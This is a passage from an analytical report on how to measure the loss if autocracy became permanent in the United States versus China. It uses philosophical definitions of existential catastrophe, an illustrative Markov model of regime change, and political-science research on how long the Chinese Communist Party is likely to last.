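A loss can also occur long before people feel it. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord draws the value of humanity's condition over time as a curve and measures an action's effect as the area between the original curve and the altered one. In the United States, the curves with and without entrenchment would probably separate at once, as people lost their elections and courts. In China, they might run close together for decades, until reform would have come. The expected value of China's future would still fall on the day of entrenchment, because the later reform would become impossible that day.

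In an online discussion, *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*, one participant preferred to draw a curve for each option and compare the curves directly, without treating any of them as the default. This is useful here because people have to say what they think China would be like in 2060 or 2100 without entrenchment, which they can avoid if they just refer to "the status quo".

### Bad news and new losses

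If a definition depends on prospects, it matters whose estimate of them it uses, because estimates change when people learn things. Greaves illustrates the problem with a case called Secret Lock-in. A totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world and life becomes grim for most people. They organise a resistance and reasonably hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. Only the regime's inner circle knows that powerful AI has already made this impossible. If the public later finds out, is the discovery another catastrophe?

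Finding conclusive proof does not seem to be an existential catastrophe, since the regime was just as permanent the day before. But the proof lowers people's expected value from 64 to 10 on the scale used above, if they had thought there was a 10% chance that the regime was permanent and were sure of regaining decent government otherwise.

Greaves's solution uses a distinction from decision theory between two ways of adjusting probabilities for an event. Conditioning updates beliefs as one should on learning that the event has happened, while counterfactual imaging estimates what the event would bring about. Imaging moves the probability of each possible future without the event to the futures that would follow if the event happened, and keeps earlier facts fixed. For example, conditioning on a scan that shows a tumour lowers a patient's life expectancy because the scan is evidence of the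 tumour, but imaging on it doesn't because the scan didn't cause the tumour.

In Secret Lock-in, conditioning on the discovery lowers expected value from 64 to 10. With imaging it stays at 64. The regime was 90% likely to be beatable, and finding evidence to the contrary wouldn't change that, so most of the probability goes to futures in which the evidence is misleading. The takeover is a catastrophe, and the discovery is only evidence of one. Greaves acknowledges that conditioning might do little practical harm, but she prefers imaging, and she writes the test as an inequality:

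E[V, p] − E[V, p_C] > α × (E[V, p] − E[V, p_X])

Here V is the value of the future and p is the set of probabilities that the evidence supports. p_C is p after imaging on the event C, and p_X is p after imaging on immediate, painless extinction. The left side is the expected value that C would destroy, and the bracket on the right is the expected value that extinction would destroy. C is an existential catastrophe if it destroys more than a fraction α of that amount. Greaves suggests 90% for α, though she thinks 50% would be reasonable too. Her preferred definition also requires the loss to be permanent.

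In an online discussion of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, a reader objected that finding a comet on course for Earth would count as a catastrophe if probabilities depended on what people know. One of the two replied that they had specified objective probabilities to avoid this problem, and suggested imagining an outside observer who is well informed but doesn't know everything. Greaves considers objective chances a serious alternative, but she finds it unclear which science should supply them. She cites President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of all-out nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis was between one in three and even, which seems meaningful even if physics is deterministic.

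The distinction between a loss and the news of it could matter for China. An American coup would be hard to miss, but the Chinese regime could become permanent without any public event, and most residents might learn of it years later. A comparison that started when they found out would start too late to count the loss.

Greaves also considers dropping probabilities and defining a catastrophe by the value that an event actually destroys. A takeover that everyone expected to be permanent would then not be a catastrophe if it collapsed after a year. Helping someone across the road would be a catastrophe if it led, through an unpredictable chain of effects, to a totalitarian takeover a century later. She finds this a little strange but not clearly wrong. Comparing countries would still require probabilities under this definition, because a historian in 2150 could see how an entrenched China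 had turned out but could only estimate how it would have turned out otherwise.

### Losses that people already expect

Greaves's inequality is risky to use for comparing China and the United States because it can assign zero loss to a lock-in that has already happened. Suppose a permanent lock-in happened in 2010 and everyone has known about it since. The probabilities in 2023 already reflect it, so imaging on it changes nothing and the measured loss is zero. Greaves calls this the problem of old catastrophes, and one reply she offers is to use the probabilities from before the event.

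A milder version occurs before an event that people think is likely. Futures in which the event happens anyway contribute nothing to the left side of the inequality. If an American takeover is already 90% likely and would reduce the value of life from 64 to 10, expected value beforehand is only 15.4 and the measured loss is 5.4. Greaves accepts that when a bad outcome is nearly certain, its arrival isn't an existential catastrophe, although avoiding it would be a eucatastrophe.

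That may be acceptable for defining a term, but it would distort a comparison between countries, because the loss would look smaller in the country where people already thought a takeover was more likely. The expected-future baseline avoids this by averaging only over futures without the entrenchment. The American loss is then 54, however likely the takeover had become.

### A loss confined to one country

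These definitions concern humanity as a whole, and permanent autocracy in one country would often fall short of them. Suppose the futures of the world's 8.3 billion people are worth 50 points each on average, where 0 is as good as extinction. Humanity's expected value is then 415 billion points. A loss of 15 points for each of 1.4 billion Chinese residents would remove 5.1% of it, and a loss of 54 points for each of 343 million Americans would remove 4.5%. Both losses are far below 50%, let alone 90%. Bostrom's word "drastic" seems to exclude them too.

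Two assumptions could change this, the first being how bad the regime is. If life under it were worth −1,000, the American loss would be 88% of humanity's expected value. The Chinese loss would be more than three times that expected value, because such a regime would be far worse than extinction.

The other assumption is that each country's share of the future matches its share of today's population. Forethought suggests that someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to start with a coup in the country that leads in AI. Even without conquest, a few powers could divide up the resources of space, and *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that this division might last indefinitely because the distances between stars favour defenders. A forum commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the same argument, thought that most harmful lock-ins would leave the future less than 10% as good as it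 would have been, and so count as existential catastrophes. The commenter accepted an exception for a universe split evenly between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that doesn't. A permanent autocracy in one of two leading powers could closely resemble that exception.

A loss can be important even if it falls short of the threshold. *Beyond Existential Risk* proposes paying attention to any event where decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%, and both losses above are more than forty times that. It also describes a choice about whether to create a strong world government. The government would reduce the risk of extinction from 1% to zero, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and make the future 5% less valuable at every later time. Someone who cared only about existential catastrophes would create it, giving up 5% of the future's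 value to avoid a 1% chance of losing all of it.

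## How does the ranking change with the baseline?

The model below illustrates how much results can differ between baselines. It is original to this report, and all its values are invented. It is much too simple to forecast anything, but readers can use it to change one assumption at a time and see how the ranking changes.

The model scores each year of a person's life by the kind of government she lives under. A year in a democracy scores 1, a year under an ordinary autocracy (one that could still fall or reform) scores 0.4, and a year under an entrenched autocracy scores 0.2. Ordinary autocracy scores higher than entrenched autocracy because rulers who depend on human soldiers and officials have some reason to hold back. The model starts the United States as a democracy and China as an ordinary autocracy, and assumes that entrenchment happens today in both. It treats the two entrenched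 regimes as equally bad, which may well be wrong.

Over several centuries, "per head" means per place in the population, with each place filled by one person after another. The number of places stays fixed at first, with four in China for every one in the United States.

### Baselines that need no forecast

On the status-quo baseline, an American loses 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 a year and a Chinese resident loses 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. The American loss per head is four times as large, but there are four Chinese residents for each American, so the total losses are equal.

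Under the best-attainable baseline, both countries could have been democracies in every year, so each resident of either country loses 0.8 a year. China's total loss is four times that of the United States. Using a fixed standard of decent government as the baseline gives the same ranking.

Switching from the first baseline to the second changes the comparison from a tie to a fourfold difference, even without new information about either country.

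### The expected future with common rates

The expected-future baseline needs a forecast. In a very simple one, an autocracy in either country has a 1% chance each year of becoming a democracy, and a democracy has a 0.5% chance of becoming an autocracy. This is a Markov chain, which means the chance of a change depends only on the present state. In this model, an autocracy that has lasted seventy years is just as likely to become a democracy in the next year as a new one.

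Call the two rates a and b, and let q(t) be the probability that a country is a democracy in year t. It will be a democracy the following year if it is one now and survives, or if it is an autocracy now and changes:

q(t+1) = (1 − b) × q(t) + a × (1 − q(t))

In the long run q settles at a level q\* that this step leaves unchanged. Putting q\* on both sides and solving gives

q\* = a / (a + b) = 0.01 / 0.015 = 2/3

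Subtracting q\* from both sides of the first equation shows that the distance from q\* shrinks by the same factor, 1 − a − b, every year. Therefore

q(t) = q\* + (q(0) − q\*) × (1 − a − b)^t

The United States starts at q(0) = 1 and China at q(0) = 0. Their probabilities of democracy are

United States: 2/3 + 1/3 × 0.985^t

China: 2/3 − 2/3 × 0.985^t

The gap between them is 0.985^t, which starts at 1 and halves about every 46 years. Nicolas Privault proves the same result in a text on Markov chains by diagonalising the matrix of transition probabilities. He concludes that the starting state hardly matters after a long enough time.

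The loss in any year is 0.2 + 0.6 × q(t). The 0.2 is the difference between ordinary and entrenched autocracy, which residents lose in any case, and the 0.6 is the extra value of democracy, which they lose only if they would have had it. Adding up the years gives these results:

| Years counted | US loss per head | Chinese loss per head | US loss ÷ Chinese loss | China's total loss ÷ US total loss |
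|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4.00 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 37.1 | 15.9 | 2.34 | 1.7 |
| 200 | 132.7 | 94.6 | 1.40 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | 613.3 | 573.3 | 1.07 | 3.7 |

The first row matches the status-quo result because neither country has had time to change in the first year. Over 50 years, the United States would have been a democracy about 90% of the time on average and China about 20%. Despite this large gap, China's total loss is larger, by about 1.7 to 1. Over 1,000 years, the results are close to those of the best-attainable baseline, even though the probability of Chinese democracy never exceeds two-thirds in this forecast.

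These rates are invented, but some historical estimates are similar in size. *Quantifying the 'end of history' through a Bayesian Markov-chain approach* (Klimm, 2022) fits a Markov chain with 21 levels of democracy to records from nearly 200 countries between 1800 and 2018. In that chain, a full autocracy takes an average of 84 years to become some kind of democracy, and a full democracy takes an average of 337 years to become an autocracy. In the two-state model, these times correspond to rates of about 1.2% and 0.3% a year. With those rates, the ratio of losses per head is 2.25 over 50 years and 1.36 over 200, nearly the same as the figures in the table.

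The two-state model leaves out partial democracies. With Klimm's lifetimes, countries in this model would be democratic 80% of the time in the long run, whereas the full chain ends with 46% of countries as full democracies, 26% as partial ones and 28% as autocracies. A country that leaves autocracy often becomes only a partial democracy, and regimes in the middle of the scale are less stable. If a year in a partial democracy is worth 0.7, Klimm's shares imply a long-run loss of about 0.55 per head per year. The two-state model with the invented rates gives 0.6, so leaving out partial democracies doesn't matter much here.

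### What remains of the American head start

The difference between the two losses grows from 21 after 50 years to 38 after 200, and it levels off at 40. The ratio in the table gets close to 1 only because both losses keep growing.

Adding up 0.985^t over all future years gives 1/(a + b), or about 67. An American place in the population can therefore expect about 67 more years of democracy than a Chinese one, however far ahead one looks. Each of those years is worth 0.6 more than a year of ordinary autocracy, which gives the 40. The American loss per head is therefore always considerably larger in absolute terms, although the ratio between the two losses eventually becomes almost equal to 1. Ranking total losses means comparing this ratio with the population ratio.

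The expression 1/(a + b) also shows that the American head start is large only if a and b are both small, so that autocracies and democracies both last. Christian Tarsney points out in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* that bringing about a good state of the world makes a lasting difference only if that state persists and the bad state that would have existed in its place would have persisted too. If the world would soon have left the bad state anyway, bringing about the good one gains little.

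The same long-run share can come from very different rates, as Privault notes. Rates of 0.1% and 0.05% also lead to democracy two-thirds of the time, but transitions take ten times as long. The ratio of losses per head would then be 3.70 over 50 years and still 1.79 over 1,000 years. Two people could therefore agree on how often China and the United States will be democracies in the distant future and still disagree about the next few centuries.

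Stopping the count after a fixed number of years is somewhat arbitrary, because a permanent regime has no set end date. But human extinction would end both the regime and the alternative future. In Cotton-Barratt and Ord's example, a supervolcano ends the regime this way. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Tarsney's paper describes a broader class of such threats, which Tarsney calls exogenous nullifying events. These come from outside and wipe out the difference that somebody tried to make.

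The model can include them as a yearly probability that the comparison ends. At 1% a year, the comparison lasts 100 years on average and the ratio of expected losses per head is 1.55. A fixed cut-off at 100 years would give 1.79. The random ending gives a lower ratio because some possible futures are very long, and in those the two countries have time to become alike. At 0.1% a year, the ratio is 1.07. Discounting future years at 1% or 0.1% would give the same results, so the less weight someone gives distant generations, the more the American head start counts.

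### When the gap does not close

Two countries with the same rates converge unless a and b are both 0 or both 1. If both are 0, nothing ever changes, and the expected future is the status quo. If both are 1, each country switches every year, and the two are always in opposite states.

The yearly losses per head in the two countries would converge even if China never democratized. If autocracies never became democracies and democracies still failed at 0.5% a year, the United States would eventually become an ordinary autocracy too, and the loss would approach 0.2 in both countries.

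The assumption that the two countries have the same rates is much more doubtful. Suppose instead that China has a 0.2% yearly chance of becoming a democracy and, after that, a 0.5% yearly chance of reverting. Suppose the United States has a 0.2% yearly chance of becoming an autocracy and, after that, a 1% yearly chance of recovering. In the long run, China would be a democracy 29% of the time and the United States 83%. The yearly losses per head would be 0.37 for China and 0.70 for the United States.

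With these rates, the cumulative American loss per head is 3.43 times the Chinese one over 50 years, 2.64 times over 200 and 2.04 times over 1,000, and it never falls below about 1.9 times, however long the regimes last. Because China has four residents for every American one, its total loss is still larger, but it is only about 1.2 times the American total over 50 years and at most 2.1 times over longer periods.

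Klimm's paper shows how much depends on this assumption. When Klimm estimated a separate chain for each country with at least 150 years of data, China's long-run future was largely autocratic and that of the United States largely democratic. These estimates are weak because a single country has few regime changes, but they show that the convergence comes from pooling the countries. It also comes partly from the statistical method, which gives every possible transition a small positive probability, even those that have never happened. This guarantees that all starting points lead to the same long-run distribution.

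The rates could also change as a regime ages. Klimm found that a model using only a country's current score fitted the data better than models that also used earlier scores. But the test went back at most seven years, so it couldn't show whether a regime that has lasted seventy years is more secure than one that has lasted twenty.

*Critical dynamics govern the evolution of political regimes* (Uhlig, Pirker-Díaz and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of long memory in political regimes. It places countries on a two-dimensional map based on V-Dem data from 1900 to 2021 and follows their movements. One dimension runs from autocracy to democracy, and the other reflects a trade-off between electoral capability and civil liberties. Hungary has crossed much of the map, while Switzerland has barely moved. Countries tend to stay in nearly the same place for a while and then jump, and the lengths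 of these stays follow a power law. Very long stays are far more common than they would be if countries jumped at a constant rate, and as a result the average length has no clear limit.

Uhlig and colleagues estimate a power law with an exponent of about 1, which gives a stay that has already lasted 77 years a 50% chance of lasting another 77. A constant 1% chance of ending each year gives 46%, so the two assumptions nearly agree over that period. They differ widely over another 1,000 years, where the power law gives a 7% chance of no change and the constant rate gives 0.004%.

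These figures can't be applied directly to the Communist Party, which has governed China for 77 years. A stay in the study is a period with almost no institutional change, and Chinese institutions have changed a good deal since 1949 under the same party. Uhlig and colleagues also checked their simulation against only three decades of data, from 1990 to 2020. The study better supports the general point that a long-lived regime may be harder to remove than its average failure rate suggests. If so, the American head start would last longer.

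Uncertainty about the rates has a similar effect. Suppose an analyst thinks China's yearly chance of becoming a democracy is equally likely to be 2% or zero, and keeps the yearly chance of reverting at 0.5%. Averaging the two rates gives 1%, which implies that China would be a democracy two-thirds of the time in the long run. But the long-run share is 80% if the true rate is 2% and zero if the true rate is zero, so the expected share is 40%. With the American rates unchanged at 1% and 0.5%, the long-run American loss per head would then be 1.36 times the Chinese loss, instead of equal to it. Analysts should therefore work out the outcome for each possible rate and average the outcomes, because averaging the rates first overstates China's prospects of democracy.

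In a rival lock-in, some other permanent regime would have come along later. This could also stop the two countries from converging, because either might be locked in before it had caught up or declined.

### Conditions for a reversal

Let v be the value of a year under ordinary autocracy, e its value under an entrenched one, and q the average probability of democracy over the whole period. Then, per year,

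loss per head = (v − e) + (1 − v) × q

If v and e are the same in both countries, only q can differ, so the loss per head is larger in China only if China's expected share of democratic years is larger than America's.

With common rates, the ranking never reverses. China starts behind and the gap of 0.985^t never reaches zero, so the losses per head get closer without changing order. A reversal requires China to have better prospects than the United States for long enough to make up for the decades in which it was behind.

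The ranking can take a long time to reverse. Suppose China has a 2% yearly chance of becoming a democracy and a 0.5% chance of reverting, while American democracy has a 1% yearly chance of failing and, once lost, a 1% chance of recovering. In the long run, China would be a democracy 80% of the time and the United States 50% of the time. China's yearly loss per head would overtake the American one after 64 years. But the cumulative loss per head would remain larger in the United States for about 188 years, because it includes the early decades, when the American loss is greater. Over a single century, Americans would therefore still lose more each, even under assumptions this favourable to China.

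The ranking by total loss reverses much more easily. China's total is larger whenever the American loss per head, divided by the Chinese one, is below the population ratio. With the values of the model and four residents to one, this condition simplifies to

q(US) < 1 + 4 × q(China)

A probability can't be higher than 1, so China's total loss is larger in every case except the one the status-quo baseline assumes. In that case, American democracy is certain to last, Chinese democracy is certain never to come, and the two totals are equal.

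### The value of ordinary autocracy

The condition looks less decisive if the value of 0.4 is in doubt, because people disagree a lot about how bad life under an ordinary autocracy is. Some think China is already close to an entrenched regime. The table shows the ratio of American to Chinese loss per head for four values, using the common rates of 1% and 0.5%.

| Value of a year under ordinary autocracy | 1 year (status quo) | 50 years | 200 years | 1,000 years |
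|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | No Chinese loss | 4.62 | 1.70 | 1.11 |
| 0.3 | 8.00 | 3.09 | 1.53 | 1.09 |
| 0.4 | 4.00 | 2.34 | 1.40 | 1.07 |
| 0.6 | 2.00 | 1.59 | 1.22 | 1.04 |

The status-quo result is extremely sensitive to the value assigned to life in China today. At 0.3, China's total loss is half the American loss; at 0.4, the two are equal; and at 0.6, China's is twice as large. The tie therefore depends on choosing 0.4, and a small disagreement about what life in China is like would break it in either direction.

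The expected-future result is more stable, and over 1,000 years it hardly depends on the value placed on ordinary autocracy. Over 50 years that value still matters somewhat. Someone who thinks ordinary autocracy is no better than the entrenched kind would find the American total slightly larger, by about 1.2 to 1, because the ratio of 4.62 exceeds the population ratio. All the other expected-future results in the table give China the larger total.

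Rating entrenched autocracy lower has the same effect as rating ordinary autocracy higher, because the ratios depend on how far up ordinary autocracy lies on the scale from entrenched autocracy to democracy. If entrenched autocracy is worth −0.2 and ordinary autocracy stays at 0.4, ordinary autocracy is halfway up the scale, and the ratios are the same as in the bottom row.

### Population weights

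The population ratio of four to one is accurate today. *China's elderly now outnumber children for the first time* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that China's population fell by 3.4 million in 2025. Dividing the new total by the American estimate for July 2026 in the U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives a ratio of 4.1. United Nations estimates, such as those Worldometer lists for 2026, give a ratio between 4.0 and 4.1.

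The ratio of China's population to America's, now about four, will probably fall. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) lists China among the countries whose populations have already peaked, and projects that the United States will keep growing until at least 2054, mainly through immigration. IntelliNews' *World population set to peak decades sooner than previously projected* reports that the same projections put China's population at 633 million by 2100. Even if the American population stayed at its present size, the ratio would then be 1.85. For the ratio to stay at four, the American population would have to fall to about 158 million.

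Projections this far ahead are uncertain, and births are a major reason. The United Nations generally assumes that fertility will recover slightly in countries where women have fewer than two children on average. If that doesn't happen in China, its population will be even smaller than projected. The American figure could fall as well. In November 2026 the Census Bureau said that growth had slowed in 2025 and that it expected an eventual decline, according to Newsroom America's *Census Bureau Releases New Population Estimates and Projections Through 2100* (2026). Entrenchment could also change the numbers, for instance if fewer people wanted to move to an autocratic United States, but the model uses the same population with and without entrenchment.

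The second-to-last column of the next table uses a constant ratio of 4. The last column assumes the ratio falls linearly from 4 today to 1.85 in 2100 and then stays there. A number below 1 means that the American total is larger.

| Baseline | Years counted | US loss per head ÷ Chinese loss per head | China's total ÷ US total, constant population | China's total ÷ US total, falling Chinese population |
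|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 50 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Status quo | 1,000 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Best attainable | 50 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 3.29 |
| Best attainable | 1,000 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 1.93 |
| Expected future, common rates | 50 | 2.34 | 1.71 | 1.37 |
| Expected future, common rates | 1,000 | 1.07 | 3.74 | 1.77 |
| Expected future, different rates | 50 | 3.43 | 1.17 | 0.95 |
| Expected future, different rates | 1,000 | 2.04 | 1.96 | 0.93 |

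On the status-quo baseline, where the two losses were tied, the falling population makes the American loss larger. With common rates, China's total remains larger, but over 1,000 years its ratio to the American total falls from 3.7 to less than 2. The American total becomes larger when poor prospects for Chinese democracy are combined with a shrinking Chinese population. Poor prospects alone aren't enough, and neither is a shrinking population with common rates. The margin is only a few percent at 50 and 1,000 years, but it is about 1.2 to 1 over 200 years, because China's population has already fallen by then while its chance of democracy is still catching up with its long-run level.

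The ranking depends much more on China's expected future when the population ratio is 1.85 to one than when it is four to one. If the United States would have been a democracy 80% of the time, China's total loss is larger only if China would have been a democracy at least 28% of the time.

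## What would China have become otherwise?

Specialists have been predicting Chinese democracy for thirty years, often giving dates, several of which have passed. One could infer from this record that entrenching the Communist Party would change little, because the party would have stayed in power anyway. Old forecasts, the histories of similar regimes and current forecasters' estimates offer ways to check that claim.

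If the party fell, another dictatorship could replace it. China could also become a democracy with the party still in existence, if the party held free elections and competed in them. Or life could become freer while the party continued to rule undemocratically. Entrenchment would rule out the party's fall, democracy, and a freer life under the party, and the odds of one are a poor guide to the odds of another.

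### A forecast from income and schooling

Henry Rowen of Stanford University predicted in 1996 that China would be Partly Free by 2015. In *When Will the Chinese People Be Free?* (2007), he kept that date and added that China would be Free by 2025. The labels come from Freedom House, an American organisation that classes each country as Free, Partly Free or Not Free based on its political rights and civil liberties.

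Rowen based his 1996 prediction on a pattern in the ratings. Apart from oil exporters, every country that produced at least $8,000 per person a year was rated at least Partly Free. In a passage quoted in the Chicago Tribune, Rowen wrote that the pattern still held in 2005, when every country above that line except Singapore was Free. China was growing fast enough to cross the line by 2015, so he expected its politics to fit the pattern.

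In *China is Moving Towards Democracy*, an abridged reprint of the 2007 article, Rowen (2010) wrote that Chinese output per person had reached about $6,000 and that growth of 7% a year would raise it to $10,000 by 2015. Rowen expected the average schooling of adults over 25 to rise from 5.74 years in 2000 to almost 8 by 2025. Schooling matters in this theory because it makes political action easier to organise and people harder for demagogues to win over.

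Rowen also argued that China was less free in 2007 than its income suggested because its institutions had not yet caught up with its economy. The economist Robert Barro had studied more than 100 countries and found that income and primary schooling predict political freedom, but that institutions take about two decades to catch up.

China is still an autocracy. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) classes it as Not Free and gives it 9 points out of 100, with 11 out of 60 for civil liberties and −2 out of 40 for political rights. The political score is negative because China earns one point for its efforts against corruption and loses three for deliberately changing the ethnic make-up of regions such as Xinjiang and Tibet. Nord and colleagues place China at the bottom of V-Dem's index with countries including Myanmar, North Korea and Belarus.

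Slow growth can't explain why Rowen's forecast failed, because China's economy kept growing. But Rowen may have misread the theory. Chin (2017), in *The Longest March*, reran Rowen's forecasting model and found that it doesn't predict democracy in China before 2030–35. If so, the absence of democracy in 2026 is almost no evidence against the idea that wealth eventually brings it.

The failure of the 2015 prediction is more informative. Partly Free is a low bar, and China hasn't come near it. Rowen thought a modern economy was incompatible with comprehensive party control, so the party would have to either give up that control or accept stagnation. For a long time, the party kept control and the economy kept growing.

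Economists also disagree about whether income causes democracy at all. Rowen acknowledged work by Daron Acemoglu and other economists who found that the two go together but saw no evidence that income causes democracy. In their account, some countries set out long ago on a path that led to both wealth and democracy, while others took a path of dictatorship and slower growth. China would then have become richer without leaving the path of dictatorship, and its income would be a weak reason to expect a change. Given this disagreement, it seems better to start from how often regimes like China's have fallen and then adjust the estimate slightly for income.

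### The case for eventual change

The political scientist Minxin Pei was more cautious than Rowen. In *How Will China Democratize?* (2007), he thought it premature to name a date for democratization and warned against underestimating the party's will and skill in holding on to power. A few years later, he was more willing to name a date.

The later argument is partly about the party's age. Hot Air's *Is China's Communist Party doomed?* (2012), a repost of one of Pei's essays, lists the most durable one-party regimes as the Soviet Communist Party (74 years), the Kuomintang in Taiwan (73) and Mexico's ruling party (71). The Chinese party had then governed for 63 years. In an essay reposted as Hot Air's *Five ways China could become a democracy* (2013), Pei called the probability of a transition within 10 to 15 years "both real and high".

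That window closes in 2028. The party has governed for 77 years, longer than any of the three regimes on Pei's list. Three cases are weak evidence of a limit on how long such regimes can last, and a party that outlasts them might be overdue to fall or unusually strong.

The income argument has the same weakness. The 2012 essay said that autocracies tend to fall when income is between $1,000 and $6,000 per person, and that China was already past that range. An autocracy that has survived past that range could still fall later or could be an exception to the pattern, and income alone can't show which.

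Pei's account of how one-party rule might end is more useful than the dates predicted for it. *Transition in China?* describes a long period of decay followed by a rapid breakdown. The most likely course in China is what Pei calls a "refolution", in which limited reform from above gets out of hand and turns into revolution. If one-party regimes do end like this, apparent calm is weak evidence of safety. *The Twilight of Communist Party Rule in China* (The American Interest, 2015) predicts decline but grants that no other autocracy has been as successful since the Cold War. The party survived the mass protests of 1989, the Soviet collapse and two financial crises.

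Bruce Gilley, another political scientist, predicted in 2004 that China would begin a democratic transition around 2020 and no later than 2030. In *The Young and the Restless* (2019), Gilley still considered the country ripe for one. Income per person had risen from half that of a typical developing country in 1996 to one and a half times that of a typical developing country, while the World Bank's measures of China's governance had not improved. Gilley also saw a source of unrest outside the big cities, among young men who can't find wives. China had 17 million more men than women aged 20 to 40.

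Gilley expected pressure within the elite for Xi Jinping to step down in 2022, but Xi took a third term as party leader that year. Gilley also concedes that, based on large datasets, the regime is far more likely to survive than to undergo a transition, but argues that a forecast is only interesting before the odds have shifted. That is a reasonable defence of Gilley's project, but an expected-future baseline has to use the current odds.

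### Why the party has lasted

Andrew Nathan of Columbia University gave the best-known explanation of the party's survival in a 2003 article, *Authoritarian Resilience*. He argued that the party had built working institutions in which leaders handed over power by accepted rules, officials were promoted more on merit, government bodies had separate and specialised jobs, and citizens could complain in ways that did not threaten the regime.

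Xi has since dismantled the first of these, the rules for succession. The constitution no longer limits the president to two terms, and Gilley notes that Xi did not install a successor in 2017, when custom called for one. Nine years later the party is still in power. The rules may have mattered less than Nathan thought, or their absence may matter only when Xi dies or becomes too ill to rule.

A rival explanation is how the regime began. Levitsky and Way (2022), in *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability*, count twenty regimes since 1900 that came out of violent social revolutions, including those in China, Russia, Cuba, Vietnam and Iran. *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability*, by Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues, covers every authoritarian regime between 1900 and 2015. In its data, 71% of these revolutionary regimes lasted at least thirty years, against 19% of other autocracies,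 and their yearly rate of breakdown was barely a fifth of the usual one.

Levitsky and Way think that war explains the difference. Revolutionaries attack powerful interests at home and abroad, which provokes civil war or invasion. Some of the new regimes lose and disappear. The survivors end up with a united leadership, a large and loyal security force, and no rival organisations left in society. These protect the regime against elite splits, coups and mass protest, the usual ways autocracies end.

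The protections wear out at different speeds. Unity among the leaders weakens first, as the founders die and the threat of war recedes. In 1989, almost all the veterans of the Long March of the 1930s saw the Tiananmen protests as a fight to the finish, and they united the leadership behind a crackdown. China no longer has leaders of that standing. Levitsky and Way also expect ageing revolutionary regimes to become somewhat less able to fire on crowds, because later generations of officers are ordinary professionals with less conviction. But they found that China's capacity for surveillance had grown, and that its independent organisations showed no sign of recovering after decades of economic growth.

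Recent reports fit this mixture. Asia Society's *Can Beijing Contain Public Frustration over High Inequality* considered mass unrest unlikely in 2026. It expects such systems to break at the top, and found little evidence of a split there. Freedom House recorded more local protests during 2025, as well as a purge in October, when the party expelled nine generals, including a vice chairman of the commission that runs the armed forces. A purge that large could mean that Xi is in full control or that he is worried, and outsiders have little way of telling which.

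### How often such regimes fall

The standard dataset on the survival of autocracies covers 280 regimes between 1946 and 2010. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, defines a regime by the rules that decide which group its leaders can come from. By this definition, Iran has had two autocratic regimes since 1925, the monarchy and the Islamic Republic, although it has never had a democratic period.

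The median autocratic regime lasted 14 years, and military and personal dictatorships lasted only eight. Party regimes lasted much longer, about as long as whole periods of unbroken autocracy, which have a median of 23 years in one of the datasets Geddes and colleagues use for comparison. If party regimes have a median of 23 years and fall at a constant rate, about 3% of them fall each year.

For a party born in revolution, a 3% annual chance of falling is probably too high. Levitsky and Way's survival figure of 71% over thirty years corresponds to about 1.1% a year. As a rough check, fifteen regimes on their list governed for a total of 684 years up to 2022, and seven of them fell, or about 1% a year. This count leaves out China and the four regimes that lost a war within their first few years.

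A regime's risk of falling may change with age, which a constant rate would hide. Only four regimes on the list have lasted more than seventy years, in Mexico, the Soviet Union, China and Vietnam. They have spent about 28 years in total past that age, and the Mexican and Soviet regimes fell in that time. That is a rate of 7% a year, which supports Pei. But with only two falls, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 1% and 25%, and the power law that Uhlig and colleagues found for political change in general suggests that regimes become more secure with age. For now, there is little reason to move far from 1%.

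### What comes after a fall

More than half of the autocracies that fell between 1946 and 2010 gave way to another autocracy, but democracy became a more likely outcome late in the period. Geddes and colleagues found that after 1990, about two out of three party regimes that fell were followed by democracy, and the share across the former communist world was 61%.

Some features of China make two-thirds look optimistic. Geddes and colleagues found that democracy followed nearly three-quarters of regimes that left without being forced out, but fewer than one in five of those removed by coups, uprisings or other force. More than 60% of party regimes that fell were forced out. If party regimes democratise at the same rates as others after each kind of exit, only about 40% of their falls would lead to democracy. As Geddes and colleagues warn, the comparison leaves out other differences between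 countries, so the way a regime falls may not decide the outcome.

Xi's accumulation of power also counts against a transition to democracy. After 1990, about half of the personal dictatorships that fell became democracies, compared with two-thirds of the party regimes that fell. But personal dictatorships fall sooner, so a more personal regime in China could be more likely to collapse and less likely to be replaced by a democracy if it did.

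Competitive elections under an autocracy seem to make democracy more likely after it falls. Brownlee's *Portents of Pluralism* studied 158 regimes between 1975 and 2004. Autocracies that allowed real electoral competition were no more likely than others to lose power, but when they did, electoral democracy was significantly more likely to follow. China has no such competition. Freedom House reports that even in village and county elections, officials often keep independent candidates off the ballot or out of office.

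The years after 1990 may also have been unusually good for democratisation. Nord and colleagues counted 27 countries moving towards democracy in 2005 and only 18 in 2025. Autocracies that start to democratise still succeed 70% of the time, but China hasn't started.

### Taiwan, South Korea and Russia

Hopes that China would have democratized usually rest on Taiwan and South Korea. Both grew quickly under long dictatorships and became democracies in the late 1980s and the 1990s. In Taiwan, the ruling Kuomintang lifted martial law, allowed competitive elections and eventually lost one. It remains a major party, and the Taipei Times (2012) suggests that the Chinese Communist Party could have a similar future. The article also argues that transitions managed by the ruling elite tend to produce more stable democracies.

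These cases show that democracy can take root in a society shaped by Chinese civilisation, but they are less useful for estimating how likely it is in China. Gilley reports the common objection that Taiwan and South Korea democratised because of American pressure and internal divisions that China lacks. Unlike China, both depended on the United States for their security. Neither regime is on Levitsky and Way's list of regimes born in social revolution.

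Mexico's ruling party may be the better precedent for China's. It came out of a revolution, governed for decades without serious rivals and left office in 2000 after losing an election. But Mexico already had opposition parties that could contest that election, and China would need to allow some first.

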